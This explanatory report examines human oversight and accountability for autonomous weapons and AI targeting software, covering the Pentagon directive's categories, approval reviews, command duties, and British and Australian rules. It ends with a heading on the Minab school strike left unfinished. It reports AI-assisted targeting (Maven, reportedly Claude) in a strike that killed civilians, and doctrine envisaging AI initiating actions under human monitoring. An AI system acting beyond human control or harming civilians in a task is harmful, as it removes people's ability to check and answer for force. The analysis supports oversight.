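# Human oversight of autonomous systems in military and space operations: who questions the system, and who answers for what it does

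## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous system?

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that identifiable people decide whether the system may act, watch it, stop it if they must, and find out afterwards what it did. Armed forces and space agencies need such oversight for guns that shoot down incoming missiles, software that recommends targets for a strike, spacecraft that steer themselves, and equipment that destroys a rocket when it strays off course. Some of these systems wait for a person to approve each action. Others act faster than a person can read a screen, so people have to oversee them earlier, when deciding whether to switch them on, or later, when investigating what they did.

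To illustrate the differences, suppose a missile battery is guarding an airfield. Its radar detects an object flying low and fast. Software combines the successive radar returns into a *track*, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading, and labels the track hostile. The operator, a sergeant at a console, has twenty seconds before the object is too close to intercept. The battery fires a missile and hits a friendly aircraft that was returning to base and whose transponder had failed (the radio device that answers an electronic challenge to identify an aircraft as friendly).

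### Four kinds of system

The sergeant's options in those twenty seconds depend on the type of system she was operating. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon system *autonomous* if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little. If the battery is autonomous and nobody can interrupt it, the sergeant made her last decision when she switched it on, and the twenty seconds are of no use to her.

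An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also picks its own targets, but operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classifies it as an autonomous weapon, not as something between autonomous and manual, which seems right because it will fire unless an operator stops it.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify the object, choose when to fire and steer the missile, but the sergeant has to pick the track. If she is confused or looking at another screen, the weapon does not fire. The supervised battery fires unless she stops it, so the same lapse would let it shoot down the aircraft.

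*Decision-support* software gathers data and recommends or ranks options, while a person formally decides. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the most basic military AI similarly, as analytic tools that aggregate data and detect patterns. In this version of the case, the word "hostile" appears on a laptop in a command post, and an officer there orders a separate launcher crew to fire. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover the laptop, but it would cover the same target ranking if the manufacturer had built it into the launcher. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it equally unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive does not cover unarmed spacecraft.

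These categories describe how people use a machine at least as much as how engineers built it. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing defensive gun, since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Switching modes changes the gun's category, and policy can also change a system's category. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can run a whole mission with a person only supervising. Their operators still make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Anyone investigating the lost aircraft would therefore have to ask which mode the battery was in, as well as which model it was.

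The semi-autonomous category is ambiguous too. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as a flight of enemy aircraft or a formation of tanks, rather than a type of aircraft or tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and a commander who approved the attack on the formation may not have approved that hunt. The wording may also change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

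### In the loop, on the loop

The everyday vocabulary is older and looser than the official categories. Control engineers speak of a loop when a machine senses something, acts on it and senses again. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they contained a human. "On the loop" came later and describes a person who watches an automated process and can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the phrases to the official categories: in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop for fully autonomous ones.

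Some people who work on these weapons want to drop the phrase "human in the loop". One reason is that it misstates the rules. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the directive intentionally omits the phrase. Officials and commentators still cite it as a requirement. An article in War Room, an Army War College publication, quotes then Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force", and then attributes a human in the loop to current policy, though Hicks's sentence does not commit the department to that. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does promise a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision.

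Another complaint is that nobody says which loop they mean. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile track and releases the missile, which then turns on its own radar and steers itself to the target. The human is out of the loop if the loop covers only the steering, but in it if the loop covers the decision to shoot. The same ambiguity applies to the supervised battery at the airfield. The sergeant is out of the loop that guides the missile and on the loop that engages the track, and her commander, who ordered the battery into that mode, can claim to be in a larger loop. All of these descriptions are true, so a spokesman could choose whichever sounded best.

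DiNapoli adds that the phrase sets no standard for what the human does, which is probably the most damaging point. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on still counts as in the loop. His real example is the Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator said the human "just presses the button", and some critics would count that human as out of the loop. The sergeant's twenty seconds raise the same doubt. They may be plenty if her screen shows the raw radar picture and a list of friendly flights, but useless if it shows only a red symbol.

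The loop also draws attention to whoever was at the controls and away from those who designed them. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. According to DiNapoli, the Navy's investigation blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made those errors more likely. Steering control had passed from one console to another without the crew intending it.

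DiNapoli and Providence both also object that the phrase puts the machine's task first and fits the person in afterward. The objection is fair, but it concerns emphasis, and someone using the phrase carefully could address it.

The critics do not agree on a replacement. DiNapoli wants *meaningful human control*, a standard from the treaty debates under which people keep real influence over each use of force, and he thinks US practice already comes close to it. Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided missiles lack. The official US standard is *appropriate levels of human judgment*. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. It adds that a 2018 government paper called "appropriate"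 a flexible term. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts much of the blame for more than a dozen years of fruitless treaty talks on states' attachment to "meaningful human control".

Neither standard settles whether twenty seconds is enough. Peter Asaro, a scholar whom DiNapoli cites, offers a more usable test, since one can at least check a sergeant and a console against it. Under his test, the person should have training, good information and enough time to deliberate, and should answer for the result.

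### Command, duty and answering for the result

Command is the legal authority to tell a unit what to do and the responsibility for what it does. A commander can assign a sergeant to run the console and a contractor to do the maintenance, but still answers for what the unit does. The chain of command is the line of people who pass this authority down from the top of the government to the battery. A duty is anything that a person's post, orders or the law require them to do. Under the Department of Defense directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons has a duty to use appropriate care and to obey the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when a unit may use force.

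People use "responsible" for several different things here, and it helps to keep them apart. *Responsibility* means having a task or duty. The sergeant was responsible for checking the label. *Accountability* means having to explain what one did and bear the consequences, so she is accountable if her commander can demand an explanation and take her off the console. *Legal liability* is narrower. It exists only where a law attaches a penalty or a debt to what someone did, and an honest mistake under pressure may break no criminal law at all. (Some writers argue that autonomous weapons create a *responsibility gap*, a wrong for which one can fairly hold nobody responsible.)

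The *McCain* collision shows that people can be responsible for a system without being held accountable for it. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer who had been responsible for training on the navigation system. The people who developed and deployed that system also had responsibilities, but a news investigation that DiNapoli quotes found that none of them had faced any known consequences. Madeleine Elish, a researcher he also cites, calls the operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone," the part of the system that absorbs the blame. Hicks's assurance that a human is always responsible may well be true, but it does not specify which human, or whether anyone will hold that person accountable.

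In practice, three groups oversee an autonomous system: officers authorise its use and can order it to stop, analysts check its inputs and outputs, and investigators reconstruct events afterwards. Public debate focuses on the officers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), H.R. 9729, a House bill of July 2026, would require the Pentagon to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The paper warns that the answer to who is responsible "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

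| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Battery commander | Choose the mode, set the area and the rules for firing, and make sure the crew has trained on the system |
| Before | Software and maintenance staff | Install an approved version, test it, and tell the crew what has changed |
| Before | Analyst | Load the list of friendly flights and keep it current |
| During | Operator | Compare the label with the radar picture and the flight list, then fire, hold or stop |
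| During | Analyst | Warn the operator if the track matches a friendly flight |
| During | Battery commander | Order a halt if a warning arrives in time |
| After | Operator | Report what she saw and did |
| After | Battery commander | Take the battery out of automatic use, preserve its records, and report up the chain |
| After | Investigator | Establish what happened, and which of the earlier duties someone failed to perform |

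The sergeant may have done her part properly. If the analyst's flight list was two hours old, the sergeant checked the label against bad information, and the failure happened before the radar detected anything.

### The system's account

To find that out, the investigator needs *the system's account*: everything a system supplies about what it did and why. Much of it is a record of events. For the battery it would include:

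- sensor data, meaning the radar returns with their times, and the unanswered transponder challenge
- the track's classification, when it changed from "unknown" to "hostile", and the confidence score attached to it
- operator inputs, meaning each button the sergeant pressed and each change of mode
- the software version and its settings on the day.

Such records can be incomplete or have the wrong time, but they are traces of the events themselves. An entry reading "hostile, 0.93" is good evidence that the software produced that label and number, but weak evidence about the aircraft. The 0.93 means that 93 in 100 such tracks are hostile only if someone has tested the software and found that they are. Similarly, the *McCain*'s steering log showed which console controlled the steering, but could not show what the sailors believed.

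Some systems can generate a written rationale, a sentence or two in plain English about why they reached a result. Software composes this text from some of the available data, perhaps after the fact, and the text need not match the calculation that produced the result. The Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which relies on people rather than generated text for the explanation. It does not list the records that a weapon must keep.

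The software version is the easiest item on the list to overlook. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 and require teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Suppose the battery generates an accurate rationale: "Classified hostile on speed, altitude and absence of friendly identification." The version record shows that an update the week before lowered the score at which a track changes from "unknown" to "hostile", and that the sergeant would have seen "unknown" under the old setting.

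## Which officers must authorise, supervise and stop an autonomous weapon?

Somebody approved the airfield battery before it reached the sergeant, and somebody approved the update that lowered its threshold for "hostile". For US forces, most of the rules on who may give these approvals are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest published text dates from January 2023. The directive is precise about who authorises a weapon but vaguer about who supervises it in use, and it does not name anyone whose duty is to stop it.

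### What the design must allow

The services and agencies that build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This standard is flexible, but the directive adds specific requirements. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show a trained operator which actions she controls and which the machine will take, and give her a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. The service must also test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent trying to defeat the weapon.

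These rules do not require that a person be able to interrupt every engagement. A weapon that stays within its area and time limit could meet the requirement with nobody watching it. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closest to requiring an off switch. Their "governable" principle requires engineers to give AI capabilities "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It does not specify whether a person or the software must do this, and it would not apply to an automatic gun that contains no AI.

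The directive also accepts that weapons will sometimes hit the wrong target. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which would cover the friendly aircraft. Builders must reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which under the definition does not mean never firing. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for some autonomous weapons that decision goes to the department's top officials.

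### The senior review

A military service needs approval from three officials before formally developing an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories, and from three before fielding it, when troops first get it for operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. None of the four commands troops, so the people who approve a weapon are different from those who later order its use.

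The officials look at much the same matters each time. Before development they check designs and plans, and before fielding they check results.

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
| Performance | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and plans for testing exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
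| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Correction | Not a separate item | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The review starts fairly late, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, or at a comparable milestone for the largest programmes. Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, that the review requirement does not cover science and technology work and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A laboratory can therefore work out how a weapon will select its targets before any of the four officials has seen it.

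An approval covers only the weapon that the officials considered. If a later version's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy countermeasures it faces differ so "substantially" that it falls outside what they approved, the service must go through both reviews again. The service that owns the weapon will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. It can ask a working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers and joint staff for advice.

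In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second in command, to waive the senior review. A waiver leaves in place the requirements on design, testing and legal review elsewhere in the directive, so it mainly replaces several approvals with one. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

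### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four categories do not need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or very numerous attacks
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
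- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, and a crewed aircraft probably does too, although shooting it down may kill the crew.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the design requirement and pass testing and legal review, but it is harder to find out who exempted them. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of that decision, which the service should make before development and again before fielding. The directive does not specify who decides or who signs the record. This is probably the biggest obstacle to tracing an approval, because a service can avoid six senior signatures by describing its weapon as supervised and defensive.

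### One defensive weapon and one offensive weapon

The public cannot follow a real weapon through this process, so the two examples below apply the text of the directive to invented weapons. When DefenseScoop asked which systems were under review, one official replied, "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems", and another said that the process had started but the details were classified (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress is better placed, since the Pentagon must send it a yearly report on approvals and deployments through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

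In its supervised mode, the airfield battery defends a base with people on it, shoots at equipment, and lets the sergeant end an engagement. No under secretary has to review it. The Army would record that exemption, test the battery, have lawyers review it, certify that the crews have had the right training, and field it through the ordinary purchasing process. The update that lowered the threshold would have followed the same route. Testers should have checked that it did not degrade any critical safety feature, but nobody above the Army had to approve it.

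The exemption depends on how people use the battery. If a commander left it running with nobody at the console, or sent it forward to hunt aircraft along the front, it would need the senior review because it would no longer be a supervised weapon in local defence.

The ordinary process is also getting faster for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Each approval step gets a named owner and a deadline, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November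 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo's rules make it easier to find out who delayed a weapon. ExecutiveGov lists no duty to explain an approval, and an official who has to justify only refusals has a reason to approve. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons.

Suppose the Army wants an attack drone that would fly to a square of ground ten kilometres on a side, search for armoured vehicles for an hour and attack those it finds, with no operator choosing among them. The drone would need the senior review twice, because it is not defending anything and "armoured vehicles" is a class of target, not a specific target group that an operator has selected.

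The Army would send its request to the policy under secretary, marked for the office that Horowitz used to run. Before development, the three officials would have to be satisfied that the drone stays within its assigned square and hour, and that it breaks off or asks for input if it can't. They would also look at how its targeting logic handles things it should not hit, such as a tractor or an ambulance. Before fielding, the Army would need test results from realistic conditions, perhaps with decoys and jamming. If it later wanted the drones to attack supply trucks, it would probably have to seek approval again because the set of targets would be new.

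The drone would be semi-autonomous, and exempt from the review, if it were designed so that an operator watched the video and picked each vehicle. Its airframe, warhead and recognition software could stay the same. But under the directive, a drone with both modes needs the review even if its crews expect to use only the semi-autonomous one.

The monitoring that the officials check before fielding may be less reliable afterwards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed ten officials who were each building an AI weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons that the directive would cover, so the survey is only weak evidence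 of how the directive's monitoring works in practice.

### Commanders and operators in the field

Once a weapon is in service, the Department of Defense assigns the most specific duties to *combatant commanders*, the four-star officers who lead US forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a mission such as cyber operations. They must use the weapon as its designers, testers, trainers and approving officials intended. They must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon exempt from the senior review in a way that would require that review, unless senior officials have approved it.

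A four-star officer cannot watch a console at an airfield, so he must delegate these duties through orders. The directive does not set out separate duties for the ranks between him and the operator. Its general duty of "appropriate care" covers both the battery commander and the sergeant but does not divide the work between them, so the battery commander's written orders would have to do that.

Stopping the weapon is the least clearly assigned task. The sergeant can stop a supervised battery, but her duty to do so would have to come from the general duty of care, the rules of engagement, the weapon's safety rules or her orders. If none of those sets out when to stop, an investigator will struggle to show that she should have stopped it. The Army's leadership must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and that duty would be easier to check because the certification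 should leave a document.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive's current text may not last, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. Read literally, that definition excludes software, although the drafters may have been thinking more about AI companies that restrict how the military uses their products.

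The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls accountability a central pillar and stresses that commanders remain accountable at every level. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

The text is narrower than either description. Commanders and agency heads are "responsible and accountable" "at every level of command" for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. That would clearly cover a commander whose unit used AI to spy unlawfully on Americans, but a commander whose battery shot down a friendly aircraft would instead answer for it under ordinary military law and his orders.

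The memorandum also requires AI systems across national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This requirement is broader than the directive because it covers the targeting laptop as well as the battery, but it does not assign the corrective action to anyone.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as current. RTVI's Russian-language *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), citing the Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive but had produced no new version by the end of September. None seems to have become public by early December either. An unpublished version could exist, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell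 the defence committees about a change within 30 days, but not the public. In April the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The clues to what the update will contain are weak. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the officials who approve weapons before development, said "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. That is close to the existing standard. On the other hand, RTVI reported that in early September US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement from a draft UN text that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. The 2023 directive never contained such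 a requirement, so removing it fits existing policy. But the diplomats also removed demands for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, and those are closer to what the directive now requires.

### A command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth also wants to change who buys these weapons and prepares forces to use them. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as organised around a mission rather than a region, with its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027.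 Its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems.

Geographic combatant commanders, rather than the new commander, would probably direct the fighting. Hegseth's memo describes the new command as integrating forces from the services "in support of geographic combatant commanders". On that wording, a drone unit sent to the Pacific would still take its orders from the Pacific commander, who would have to ensure that its weapons were used only as approved. The new command would help decide what the unit carried. A plan due by 30 October was to set out the command relationships in detail.

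Special Operations Command, which has similar buying powers, shows how the roles might combine. Under the 2023 directive, its commander has the same duties as a service secretary to design and test weapons, certify operators and submit weapons for senior review. As a combatant commander, he also has the duties that come with using them. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the current commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, told a conference he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit. He added that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. If the head of the Autonomous Warfare Command gets comparable powers, the updated directive will probably have to give that officer both roles.

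The Autonomous Warfare Command could make responsibility easier to trace, since one headquarters would answer for drone programmes now scattered across the services. It could also add layers of command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that each service will set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army is also creating its own autonomy command and has not explained how the two will fit together. After an accident, the regional commander could blame the training, while the new command could blame how the unit used the drone.

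The legal basis is unsettled too. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* is probably right that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that its commander needs Senate confirmation and its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command. If Congress does not act, the planners expect Hegseth to "delegate available authorities as necessary". An investigator would then need the written delegations to establish who held which powers.

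### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

All of these arrangements start from the directive's definition of a weapon, which some critics think is the wrong place to start. Bondar and Mande, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that targeting software should itself count as an autonomous weapon.

If the officer reading the laptop in the command post lacks the time or information to dispute the label "hostile", the laptop has in effect chosen the target. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, made a similar point to a congressional human rights commission in September 2026, saying "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Yet if the directive doesn't cover the laptop, nobody has to put it through the directive's testing, training or senior review.

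Under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon has to select *and engage* targets, and a laptop cannot engage anything. If software became a weapon whenever people followed its advice, its legal category would depend on the habits of the crew using it. It would also be hard to decide which software to exclude, since the radar software that forms the track also influences the decision to fire. Just Security replies that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Tighter wording could settle the unclear cases it raises, such as the swarm and the scattered tanks.

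Just Security seems right about the definitions, but tightening them would not require anyone to test the laptop. The Pentagon could require that by extending the duties on testing, training and record-keeping to targeting software without calling it a weapon. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, suggested questions that would suit such a rule. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

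The directive requires testers to check that AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it, but only when the AI is part of a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it says that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

### Named officers in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia put more emphasis on holding particular officers accountable. British ministers use language close to the American standard. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", and that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

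The British defence ministry's rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), assign the work to Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their part of the ministry applies the rules. JSP 936 covers the laptop as well as an AI-enabled battery because it is about AI rather than weapons. If the laptop mislabelled an aircraft, an investigator could quickly find the responsible officer and ask whether anyone had assessed the laptop's risks before use. But that officer answers for an organisation's use of AI in general, and might never have heard of the battery or its update.

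Australia requires a named Accountable Officer and a document for every transfer of accountability. This is the most useful of the three approaches for reconstructing a particular accident. Suppose a purchasing office hands the battery to a brigade in March, the brigade hands it to the airfield in June, and the update arrives in July. The transfer documents would show who was accountable in July, even if that officer had changed posts by the time of the shooting. The investigator could then ask him whether he knew about the new threshold and whether he could have refused it. The signed transfer form would not show either. If he could not have refused the update, the form would have made him accountable for something he could not control.

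For the attack drone, the American directive identifies the offices that had to approve the weapon at two points and what they had to verify. For the airfield battery, there should be a legal review, test results, a certificate of training and a record that someone considered the battery exempt. An investigator would have to look in the unit's own orders to find out who was supposed to be watching the battery that day, and who could have told the sergeant to switch it off.

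## Who checks an AI's targeting recommendation before a strike?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover software that recommends targets to a command post, so the people who prepare a strike have to check its recommendations: intelligence analysts, targeting officers, lawyers, advisers on civilian harm and the commander who gives the order. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reviewers had apparently carried out most of the usual checks and had reportedly remained confident that the school was a military site.

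### From a building to a target

The sergeant at the airfield had twenty seconds because her target was moving. Staff planning an air campaign mostly target buildings and can, in principle, spend days or weeks on each one.

An intelligence analyst starts a file on the building, recording where it is, what goes on inside, what evidence supports that and how old the evidence is. Much of this comes from a central database that assigns every known site a category, such as naval base or power station. Other analysts then *vet* the target, which means judging whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. Imagery specialists can compare recent satellite photographs with older ones to see whether the place has changed.

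Targeting officers, or *targeteers*, work out what destroying the building would achieve for the commander. They choose the weapon and the exact point to hit, and estimate the damage to anything nearby. They also check the no-strike list, which covers places that forces must normally leave alone, such as hospitals and schools. If the database still records a school as a naval base, the school will probably be missing from the no-strike list.

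The next step is *validation*, in which the staff confirm that an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military lawyer first considers whether the building is a military objective, meaning that it contributes to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. She then considers whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage, and whether the planners have done everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. She advises the commander, who makes the decision.

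| Who | What they check | How an error can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | What the building is, who uses it and how old the evidence is | The newest evidence sits in a system that the analyst does not search |
| Imagery specialist | Whether the building has changed | Nobody asks for a comparison with older photographs |
| Targeting officer | What destroying it would achieve, where to aim, which weapon to use and what else the weapon would damage | The damage estimate covers the neighbours and takes the building itself to be military |
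| Civilian-harm adviser | Who lives, works or studies there, and how to reduce the danger to them | The adviser never sees the target |
| Military lawyer | Whether the attack would be lawful | The lawyer applies the law correctly to wrong facts |
| Commander | Whether to attack, and when | The staff present the target with more confidence than the evidence deserves |

Five reviewers are little more likely than one to catch a wrong database entry if they all accept it without checking. A lawyer, for example, does not normally study satellite images. She accepts that the building is a naval base and applies the law to it. Five or six reviewers would be a strong safeguard if each checked the evidence independently. If each of five reviewers missed a fifth of all errors, and their misses were unrelated, only about one error in 3,000 would get past all five.

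### Where Maven comes in

The Pentagon's main decision-support software for targeting is the *Maven Smart System*, made by the American company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

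Early in the process, Maven puts satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence about a site in one place and helps planners decide which targets come first. Later reviewers may therefore view a target in the same software that recommended it. This saves them from searching many separate systems, but makes it easy to assume the software has already checked for problems.

A "recommendation" from Maven could be a site that nobody had listed before, a higher rank for a site that analysts listed years ago, or a weapon to use against a target. Somebody should ask why the software classified a building as a base if it proposes a new target from a satellite image, and when an analyst last looked at the building if it moves an old target up the list. The reporting on Minab mostly describes a target that was already listed.

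Press accounts also disagree about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Defense One (2026) objects to calling the military's system "Claude-based", because the chatbot is one part of the larger Maven system. Even if Claude did suggest targets that day, no public account establishes that it suggested the school in Minab, or which part of Maven ranked the school.

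Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign. According to The New Indian Express, he said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information, while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April, while the Minab inquiry was under way, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its manual on how US forces choose targets. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the latest public version is from 2018. Outsiders know about the new text from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it, in an article carried by NDTV.

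A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. Today, roughly, an officer asks the software about a site and decides whether to send the site forward. In the future version, software might notice a site, order fresh satellite images of it, draft a strike plan and pass the plan along unless the officer objects. The semi-autonomous battery and the supervised one differ in the same way. Bloomberg's account does not make clear which actions AI would initiate, and ordering images is much less worrying than ordering a missile strike. The chapter goes further, however, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

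The rest of the manual is more cautious. It tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The manual calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the key updates were the AI chapter and a stronger emphasis on reducing civilian harm, and that the revision had taken several years. It is unclear whether Minab influenced any of the changes.

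When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine in June, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes current practice, so it does not contradict a chapter about the future. It is also consistent with reporting on Minab, where people reviewed and approved the target. But it does not show how much those people knew or how long they had.

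### The school and the strike

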